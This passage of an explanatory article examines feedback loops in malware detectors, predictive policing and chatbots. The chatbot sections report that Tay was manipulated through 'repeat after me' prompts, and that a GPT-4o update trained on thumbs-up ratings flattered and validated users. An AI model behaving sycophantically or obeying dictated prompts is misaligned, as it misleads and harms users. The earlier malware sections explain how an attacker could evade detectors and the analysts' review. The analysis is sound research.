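The simplest way to choose apps for the analysts is uncertainty sampling, which picks those whose scores are closest to the cut-off. It can overlook malware that the model confidently classifies as harmless. In June 2014, a ransomware family called Mecor accounted for 47% of the malware that Chen and colleagues' detector missed. Their detector and a simpler one that used uncertainty sampling both misclassified every Mecor sample. The simpler detector never sent any of them to the analysts, and its F1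 stayed low for the rest of the year. Chen and colleagues' detector selected some Mecor samples that month, and its F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July.

The method trains a neural network to place apps in a space where members of the same malware family are close together, other malware is somewhat further away, and harmless apps are far away. For each new app, it finds the nearest labelled apps and checks whether their labels match the model's verdict. Apps from a new family often land between the malicious and harmless apps, where the neighbours' labels conflict, so they go to the top of the analysts' list.

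Chen and colleagues found that neural networks did better when retraining continued from the old model's weights than when it started from scratch. A month's newly labeled apps may make up less than 1% of the training data, so a model trained from scratch learns mostly from old apps. A model that continues from the old weights has already learned those apps, so the new ones cause the largest errors and therefore the largest changes to the weights.

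### What the labels buy

Chen and colleagues tested budgets of 50 to 400 labels a month on two collections of Android apps. On the first, which ran from mid-2013 to 2018, a detector that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared eight ways of choosing apps to label. The table gives their results for BADGE, one of the best, which picks apps that the detector is uncertain about and that differ from one another. They set the false positive rate at 1% and retrained every quarter, so the monthly figures are averages.

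| Android apps tested | Labels a month | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2013–2018 | 50 | 15.2% | 0.52% |
| | 200 | 9.4% | 0.48% |
| | 400 | 7.8% | 0.50% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2020–2021 | 50 | 27.7% | 0.53% |
| | 200 | 27.7% | 0.39% |
| | 400 | 21.5% | 0.31% |
| Minnei and colleagues, 2020–2022 | none | 25.1% | 1% |
| | about 46 | 21.4% | 1% |
| | about 460 | 16.5% | 1% |
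| | all, about 4,600 | 17.8% | 1% |

The first few labels usually help most, and labelling the rest adds little. In Pendlebury and colleagues' tests, labelling 10% of apps brought DREBIN's AUT to 0.80, compared with 0.82 for labelling all of them. The choice of apps matters too. When Minnei and colleagues labelled a random 1% of apps, the detector caught slightly less malware than one that was never retrained.

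Minnei and colleagues also tested 1.5 million Windows files. Without retraining, the detector missed 43% of malware. It missed 31% when they labelled 1% of the files, 15% when they labelled 10%, and 13% when they labelled them all. But 10% of this collection is up to 150,000 files. Pendlebury and colleagues quote an estimate that an average company can label about 80 files a day, which is fewer than 60,000 in two years.

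Labeling fewer apps each month can save analysts a lot of time, but the detector may still miss much of the malware. *HYDRA* (2026) reports that its method missed a median of 39% of malware with 50 labels a month, while a competing method, DREAM, missed 41% with 400.

Results also vary greatly between collections of apps. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested Chen and colleagues' method on apps from Google Play, with 400 labels a month from July 2022 to December 2024. The method's F1 was 0.38, compared with 0.94 and 0.86 in the original tests with the same number of labels. The best detector in the new test reached 0.48.

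Part of the gap is probably due to the studies' different definitions of malware. Herzog and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least two antivirus products flagged it. Chen and colleagues had excluded doubtful cases from their 2019–2021 collection by using only apps that more than 15 products flagged and apps that none did. Another likely reason is that most of the detectors in the new test relied on a fixed list of 10,000 features, and 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. The detector that scored 0.48 could interpret new features from their names, and it scored 0.43 when the researchers restricted it to the fixed list.

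These experiments also assumed ideal analysts. The researchers treated existing labels, in most cases from later VirusTotal results, as correct and immediately available. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) tested what happens when analysts make mistakes. Its system retrained weekly on 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it caught 72% of malware with no expert reviews, 77% with 10 a day, and 89% with 80 a day. When the simulated experts recognised only 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless programs, 80 reviews a day raised detection to 82%. That was still 10 percentage points better than no reviews, but the mistakes removed about two-fifths of the gain.

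### Late labels and changing verdicts

Miller and colleagues also measured how much ignoring label delay can inflate a detector's test results. Without expert reviews, their system seemed to catch 91% of malware when trained on labels collected months after the programs first appeared, but it caught 72% when trained only on the labels available at the time. Even a test that keeps programs in chronological order can therefore overstate detection if it trains on labels that did not exist yet.

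Delayed labels can also make a drift detector useless. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) describes an experiment in which a model learned continuously from a stream of Android apps, with and without the drift detector ADWIN. When labels arrived immediately, ADWIN improved detection a lot. When they arrived one day late, the model did better overall without ADWIN, and its precision with ADWIN fell to half the original level. According to the paper, by the time ADWIN detects a change, the labels describe a situation that has already passed. The experiment covered one type of model and one collection of apps, but a one-day delay is short. The paper also cites a study in which antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most of the threats in two collections.

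Labels can also change after they arrive. According to *Maat* (2020), VirusTotal's results for the same app vary over time because antivirus companies revise their verdicts and the site adds and removes products. The products also often disagree with one another, as Zhu, Shi and colleagues note in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. In *Don't Pick the Cherry* (2019), the measured accuracy of one detection method ranged from 0.68 to 1.0, depending on how fresh the labels were, how the researchers turned the verdicts into labels, and which kind of attack they assumed.

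Malware detectors seem to decay mostly because apps really change, not because the labels are unreliable. *LAMDA* (2025) varied how many antivirus products had to flag an app before it counted as malware, up to 13. The results barely changed, and the detectors still got worse over time. The experiment didn't vary the date of the verdicts, so it doesn't show how much a detector is harmed by retraining on verdicts that antivirus companies later reverse. Verdicts tend to settle after about a year, according to work that Pendlebury and colleagues cite. Researchers can delay a test until then, but a company has to protect its customers in the meantime.

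### Training on the model's own guesses

A company could avoid the cost and delay of human labels by letting the model label new apps itself. Usually, the model's most confident predictions become "pseudo-labels", and the model is retrained on them. If the model confidently labels a new kind of malware harmless, the next version trains on that malware as an example of a harmless app. The bank that recorded every blocked application as fraud created the same kind of reinforcing loop.

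Minnei and colleagues found in experiments that retraining a detector on labels it assigned itself, called pseudo-labels, can make it worse. On Windows files, a detector that was never retrained caught 57% of malware. It caught 52% when it retrained on pseudo-labels for the 10% of new files it was most confident about, and 48% when it used the most confident 80%. Pseudo-labels did help when analysts first labelled 1% or 2% of the new apps and the model retrained on those before labelling any others. When analysts labelled more apps, pseudo-labels made little difference.

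Some methods of self-training do better. *ADAPT* (2025) reports that its method, which adjusts how confident the model must be before a verdict becomes a label, can delay the decay, though human labels may eventually be needed. *LFreeDA* (2025) avoids repeated rounds of self-training because errors can spread quickly when the drift is severe. DroidEvolver, an earlier Android detector, relied entirely on its own labels, and later work cited by Chen and colleagues found that it soon corrupted itself. The danger of self-training is well established, but its size depends on the method and on how fast the apps are changing.

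### Attackers and the analysts' list

Herzog and colleagues tested the monthly loop against disguised malware. Their attacker knows the model completely and can add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. As long as the training data contained no disguised apps, the attacker could make most detectors miss nearly all the malware they would otherwise have caught.

The researchers then added the disguised apps to the feedback loop, so analysts labelled some of them each month and the detectors retrained. In a harder version, the attacker kept adding code to an app until the detector misclassified it with enough confidence that it wasn't selected for analysts to label. The table shows each detector's F1 score.

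| Detector | No attack | Disguised malware | Disguised and kept off the analysts' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| DRMD, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| The best detector without an attack | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| MalSets | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The analysts' labels cut the attacker's success rate from over 96% to about 25% against DRMD and the detector that did best without an attack, with the attacker still allowed up to 100 additions per app. DREBIN never recovered. When the attacker also stayed off the analysts' list, two of the detectors did even worse, but DRMD did not.

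MalSets, which Herzog and colleagues designed, resists this attack because adding code can only raise an app's malware score. But harmless features therefore cannot lower the score, which is why its F1 without an attack is 0.10 below the best. MalSets also does not protect against poisoning. An attacker could put features typical of malware into harmless apps, and a model trained on them might learn to ignore those features or to flag other harmless apps.

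Instead of hiding, an attacker could try to fill the analysts' list. If analysts label 50 apps a month, 50 strange but harmless apps could take up all their time while a new family like Mecor goes unexamined. This is an inference from how the selection works, not an experimental result. Chen and colleagues make a related argument about poisoning: an attacker could submit apps designed to look uncertain, and even with correct labels these could gradually shift the model's boundary until other malware gets through. They did not test this and call the defence an open problem. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024), which introduced DREAM, also leaves deliberate attacks aside, but cites earlier work in which choosing samples for analysts helped to limit poisoning. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware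 Data Drift Detection* (2026) sets up an experiment on this kind of poisoning, in which the defender retrains on the samples that a drift detector ranks as most unusual and the attacker can't falsify their labels. Wasting the analysts' time would be easier than poisoning, because the apps would not need to affect the model.

One possible defence is to have analysts label some apps chosen at random. An attacker can influence a random selection only by submitting a great many apps. But random selection makes poorer use of the analysts' time. When Minnei and colleagues labelled 10% of Android apps, the detector caught 77% of malware if they chose the apps at random and 84% if they used the selection method BADGE.

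## Predictive policing: when a system sees only what it looks for

A malware detector that sends only some apps to analysts learns little about the rest. Software that decides where police patrol has the same problem, even if nobody is trying to deceive it. Officers come across crimes only where they go, so if the crimes they record influence the next day's patrols, the software can keep sending them to the same streets regardless of how much crime happens elsewhere.

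### How PredPol made its forecasts

The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles Police Department and the University of California, Los Angeles. It became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review. PredPol divided a city into boxes of about 500 by 500 feet and used only the type, place and time of past crimes to pick out those with the highest forecast risk.

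The method comes from the study of earthquakes. Just as an earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely, a burglary is assumed to make further burglaries nearby more likely for a while. For each box, the forecast on day t is

λ(t) = μ + the sum of θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)) over all past incidents i in the box

Here μ is the box's usual number of incidents per day, tᵢ is the date of a past incident, θ is the average number of further incidents each one sets off, and ω is the rate at which the effect fades. If μ is 0.05, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1, one burglary raises the forecast from 0.05 to 0.08 incidents a day, and the extra risk halves about every seven days.

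Some incidents enter the records because residents report them, and others because officers discover them on patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, point out that the formula makes no distinction between the two. It therefore forecasts where incidents will be recorded, which may not be where most crimes happen. The loop has four steps:

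1. The software ranks the boxes by their forecasts.
2. Officers patrol the boxes at the top of the list.
3. The police record the crimes that officers discover there, along with residents' reports from the whole city.
4. The software adds these records to its data and calculates the next day's forecasts.

If officers see a drug deal in a box they are patrolling, the forecast for that box rises and they are more likely to return. The same deal in an unpatrolled box usually leaves no record. Crime records are therefore selective labels, meaning that whether a crime is recorded depends partly on where police patrol.

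### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. To check the police records against a separate estimate of drug use, they built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square.

Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations, West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

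This first run used the police records as they stood, so it shows the algorithm reproducing an existing bias, not a feedback loop. To simulate the loop, the researchers added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The forecasts for the targeted areas then exceeded those for other areas by a growing margin.

The 20% is an assumption about how much more crime officers find when they look harder, so the simulation can't show how fast a real loop would run. But the loop's direction doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use, as Lum explains in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Even if the records were representative at the start, the extra crimes officers found would make them unrepresentative.

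### An urn model of patrols

Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with a mathematical model in which one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, he or she adds another ball of the same colour. The researchers generously assumed that officers discover crime at its true rate, and at first they left out residents' reports.

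Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of patrols in either area, and the urn starts with 30 red balls and 10 black ones. The officer goes to area A about three days in four, so about three quarters of the new balls are red. The new records match the old split even though the areas have equal crime.

In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 30 red and 10 black balls, the average final share is 75%. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, the final share has a 95% chance of falling between 29% and 71%. The correct share is 50% in all three cases, but the officer never collects the data that would show this. Early draws have a lasting effect, because each added ball changes the share less as the urn fills.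 In the retraining theory of Perdomo and colleagues, by contrast, the data depend only on the current model.

Now suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of patrols in A and 11% in B. Let x be the share of red balls. On any day, the chance of adding a red ball is x × 0.10 and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − x) × 0.11. The chance that the next ball added is red is therefore

x × 0.10 / (x × 0.10 + (1 − x) × 0.11)

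If x is 50%, this comes to 47.6%, which is A's true share of crime. But as these balls go in, the red share of the urn falls and the officer visits A less often. Once the urn is 47.6% red, only 45.2% of new balls are red. The red share of new balls is always lower than that of the urn, so the urn's red share keeps falling towards zero. Area B ends up with all the patrols, though it has only 10% more crime than A.

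This could take an extremely long time. The same formula implies that, from an even start, the number of incidents recorded in B would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before A's share fell to 10%. Real systems can move much faster because they train only on recent data, so old incidents don't accumulate and outweigh new ones. Ensign and colleagues, for example, used a 180-day window when they simulated PredPol.

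### Adding residents' reports

Residents of both areas can report crimes every day, wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues give reported incidents a weight w and discovered incidents a weight 1 − w, and assume that residents also report crime at its true rate. On an average day, the urn gains

red: (1 − w) × x × 0.10 + w × 0.10

black: (1 − w) × (1 − x) × 0.11 + w × 0.11

The urn settles when the red share of these additions equals x. The solution is

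x = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − κλ*)

where λ* is A's true share of crime, here 47.6%. The number κ is the total rate of reports, multiplied by w, divided by the difference between the two discovery rates, multiplied by 1 − w. With equal weights, κ is 0.105/0.005 = 21, and x is 11 − √(121 − 10), or 46.4%.

| Weight on residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (the true share) |
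| 50% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Even a small weight on reports stops B from getting all the patrols, and a moderate weight removes most of the error. The error is larger when the areas differ more. If B had twice as much crime as A, equal weights would give A 27% of the patrols instead of 33%. Ensign and colleagues note that forecasts are most useful when crime rates differ, because a force has little reason to favour one area when they are similar.

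How much this matters in practice depends on the type of crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures in which victims or witnesses report about 80% of recorded crimes and police at the scene about 6%. With reports and discoveries in that ratio, the formula gives A about 47% of the patrols, close to its true share. But drug possession rarely has a victim to call the police, so most records of it come from officers' own discoveries.

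### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered incidents before the software learns from them, with a larger share discarded from areas the police were more likely to patrol. If officers go to A on 90% of days, the police drop 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B.

Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10% and the officer patrols for 1,000 days, discovering about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. After the correction, about 9 remain from each area, so the records show equal crime. In general, the chance of adding a red ball becomes x × λA × (1 − x), where λA is A's crime rate, and the chance of adding a black ball becomes (1 − x) × λB × x, where λB is B's. The patrol shares cancel when one chance is divided by the other, leaving the ratio of the true crime rates.

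The method discards 82 of the 100 records in this example. Ensign and colleagues note that the police could instead keep every record and weight it in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol. Survey statisticians have used this kind of weighting since the 1950s for samples in which some people are more likely to be chosen than others. Both methods require some patrols in each area. Residents' reports don't need this filtering because they don't depend on where the officer went.

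The researchers tested the correction with Lum and Isaac's data. They compared the Oakland area with the most recorded drug incidents (609) first with the second-highest area (379), then with a randomly chosen area (7). Based on estimated drug use, the top area should have received 56.7% of patrols in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. When the urn used only discovered incidents, the top area ended up with all the patrols in both cases. Giving residents' reports equal weight reduced the error but did not remove it. With the correction, the urn settled close to the shares based on estimated drug use.

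They then applied the correction to PredPol by filtering its input data and leaving the algorithm unchanged. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, the uncorrected forecasts varied wildly and did not settle at the right shares. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but varied around the right shares. The test used the model's assumption that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they patrol. If they search people more aggressively in one area, discarding records according to the number of patrols won't remove the resulting bias.

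### Objections from the developers

PredPol's developers objected that these studies used the wrong kind of crime. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol's MacDonald said that the company did not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that the company also said it did not use arrest data. These are good objections to treating the Oakland figures as a measurement of PredPol in use. Lum answered that the Oakland data included crime reports that had led to no arrest, and that residents' reports can also be unrepresentative.

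The urn model also leaves out deterrence. Police forces send patrols to high-crime areas to try to prevent crimes as well as record them. If patrols prevent enough crime, the next forecast for the area falls and the loop corrects itself. Akpinar and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether patrols reduce crime. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction. In Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reported that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols there, so those arrests could hardly have driven a feedback loop.

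The developers also had evidence from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) described in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps of twenty boxes to patrol when they had time. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day's map came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and officers didn't know which.

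*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later compared arrests made under the two kinds of map. The Markup (2021) attributes this study to PredPol's founders. Across the divisions, the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two, and total arrests stayed about the same. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on days when police used the algorithm's map, but its boxes also contained two to three times as many reported crimes.

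| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst's days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm's days | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The ethnic shares of arrests inside the boxes did not differ significantly either, but there were so few arrests that the test could have missed a modest difference. In Southwest, arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of white people stayed at 6.

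The trial is good evidence that PredPol's maps did not produce a markedly different ethnic mix of arrests from the analysts' maps. It can't show whether both sets of maps were biased, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. It was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because the two kinds of map alternated within the same divisions. Crimes recorded on the algorithm's days could influence the analysts' later maps, and vice versa, so any drift in the shared records would have affected both sides of the comparison. Brantingham and colleagues also warn that the results may not hold for a system that uses data on arrests, or on crimes that police have more discretion to pursue.

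### When residents report at different rates

Training a model only on residents' reports keeps patrols from directly affecting the data, but the model can still choose the wrong places. Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of about 10,000 residents. Depending on the district, 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime to the police. The researchers trained a model similar to PredPol's on the simulated reports and had it choose 50 one-square-kilometre hot spots a day.

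In Usaquén, the district with the highest share of crime victims and the lowest reporting rate, the model predicted only 20% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, it predicted 126% of the true number. A square in the Rafael Uribe Uribe district needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model marked it as a hot spot.

Dividing the forecasts by each district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots close to the true number, but the model still often picked the wrong squares within a district. Correcting that would require reliable reporting rates for hundreds of small areas. The simulation did not include patrols, so it measures how much selective labels distort a model's forecasts without any feedback from the model's own decisions.

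In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated crime detection in Baltimore through both residents' reports and police patrols. They used real crime records from 2019, assumed that residents reported 40% of the crimes, and gave each officer in a neighbourhood a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so three officers would together detect 87.5% of them. Over 300 simulated days, they compared PredPol with the simpler practice of mapping where recent crimes were densest. They used eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

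PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest average gap between the shares of police that Black and white neighbourhoods received. But under PredPol, patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings when the maps used a month of data and in three when they used a longer history. A force that judged PredPol on its first few months could therefore miss this growing problem.

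The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the simulation included, and did not always match what Lum and Isaac found. With all types of crime, PredPol's patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, but with only aggravated assaults, they shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. The bias sometimes shrank because residents' reports drew patrols to new areas, whereas in the urn model the imbalance only grows. The simulation treats the city's crime records as a complete list of crimes and leaves out deterrence, so its results are better evidence of how the systems compare than of what would happen in Baltimore.

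### What police use now

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica, and SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, later took over its clients. The R Street Institute gives several reasons for caution about PredPol's results. The Los Angeles police stopped using the software in 2020, after the department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. A 2023 analysis of about 23,600 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched reported crimes. A feedback loop may not have caused this inaccuracy.

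Few police forces now buy crime forecasting as a separate product, according to the institute's review. SoundThinking includes it in a wider set of tools, and some forces combine data from cameras, facial recognition and other sources in real-time crime centres. Other forces use risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. It can flag a place with no recorded crime, so it depends less on past patrols, though police records still influence its forecasts if they determine which features count as risky. New York's police use Patternizr to find links between reported burglaries, robberies and thefts, not to choose where to patrol.

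Law enforcement agencies have also continued to make forecasts about people. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. In the United States, a September 2026 Techdirt post, citing the news site 404 Media, describes Border Patrol units that analyse people's financial activity and pass leads to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the units judge their forecasts by what officers find in these stops, they will again rely on selective labels.

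## Chatbots trained on users' reactions: Tay and GPT-4o

A company that runs a chatbot gets constant feedback from users, who answer the chatbot's replies or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If the company trains the next version on these reactions, users help decide how the chatbot behaves. A few may try to corrupt it, and many more will reward replies that please them, whether or not the replies are good.

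### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. A similar Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce, already had about 40 million users in China. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. The company apologised two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), where it likewise wrote that it had expected the AI to get better through more interaction.

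A few hours after the launch, according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database, someone posted a link to Tay's account on the message board 4chan and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Many of those readers told Tay to "repeat after me" and then dictated the tweets they wanted. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets and took the bot offline within 16 hours. By then, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (bot)* (2020).

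Microsoft had built filters and run stress tests to prevent abuse, and Tay gave safe, canned answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. In its apology, the company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability it had overlooked, but it didn't explain what the vulnerability was.

There is little evidence that Tay learned hatred from its users in a day. Users dictated some of its offensive tweets by writing "repeat after me", and a bot can copy text without learning anything. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) looked for signs that Tay had later reused the dictated text and found none. Other offensive replies weren't dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism", a reply quoted in another article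 in the AI Incident Database. The article about the 4chan post takes this reply as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language, but Tay could also have put the sentence together from text it was built on. It isn't publicly known whether "repeat after me" was a built-in command or a behavior Tay had learned.

The evidence for a feedback loop is stronger in Tay's second appearance. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put the bot back online during testing, and it was soon tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. The tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so the bot was probably replying to itself.

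### How ratings entered GPT-4o's training

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, though nobody had attacked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and tested the update, in more detail than AI companies usually give. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

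OpenAI starts from a model that has learned from a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning follows:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes several responses.
2. OpenAI scores each response with a set of reward signals. They cover questions such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.
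3. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

A reward signal is a score that training pushes the model to raise. With several signals, the result depends on how much weight each one has. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁ × signal 1 + w₂ × signal 2 + …

OpenAI hasn't published its formula or weights, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job to sell ice sculptures by post, and the model drafts a candid reply and a flattering one. The candid reply scores higher on the main signal, and the flattering one scores higher on user ratings.

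| | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid reply when user ratings make up less than a third of the total and the flattering one when they make up more, even though neither signal's scores for the two replies have changed. A modest change in the signals' weights can therefore reverse what the model learns from a whole class of conversations.

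The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. In some cases memory made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Its account includes no comparison with a version trained without the clicks, so the diagnosis is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it by experiment.

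It is also unclear how new the use of clicks was. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how the company normally shapes its models, but its later account calls the signal an addition. Willison (2025), in a blog post that takes its title from the later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years.

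A thumbs-up is harder to interpret than a thumbs-down, which, as OpenAI points out, usually means that something went wrong. A would-be ice sculptor may click thumbs-up when the chatbot praises their plan and find out six months later that the plan was bad, when the click is already in the training data. This is a form of label delay, except that the correct label may never arrive, because hardly anyone goes back to an old conversation to change a rating. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback.

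### Why the tests passed the update

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured flattery. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might do. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet turned that research into launch tests.

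OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. But the test partly counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data that had just become a reward signal. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks should get them in the test too, so the good result was weak evidence that the replies had improved. The bank whose fraud forecast matched its own distorted records had a similar problem.

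The only warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to spend time talking to each new model. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for a while, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The numbers were favourable, so OpenAI released the update despite these impressions, and later said this was the wrong call. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers.

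The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback had helped cause the problem but also helped expose it, because people who would give one compliment a thumbs-up could still notice that something was wrong after a weekend of compliments.

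### Flattery after the rollback

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also said it was changing how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction would count heavily, but it did not explain in either statement how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

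OpenAI's next generation of models was less sycophantic on at least one test. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a benchmark listing from December 2025, lists sycophancy prevalence scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model, and 4 for the GPT-5 version that reasons at length before answering.

Studies of more models are less encouraging. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models real requests for personal advice and compared the replies with human ones. People approved of the user's behaviour 39% of the time. By Lee's reading, the models did so 49 percentage points more often, or about 88% of the time, but some news reports said "49% more often", which would be about 58%. The researchers also chose about 2,000 posts from a Reddit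 forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all cases in which most commenters had said yes. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

The same study ran an experiment with 2,405 people. After a single conversation with a flattering model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. In one exploratory measure, 50% apologised or admitted a fault after talking to the flattering model, compared with 75% otherwise. People also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on satisfaction or repeat visits would therefore reward the version that makes its users behave worse.

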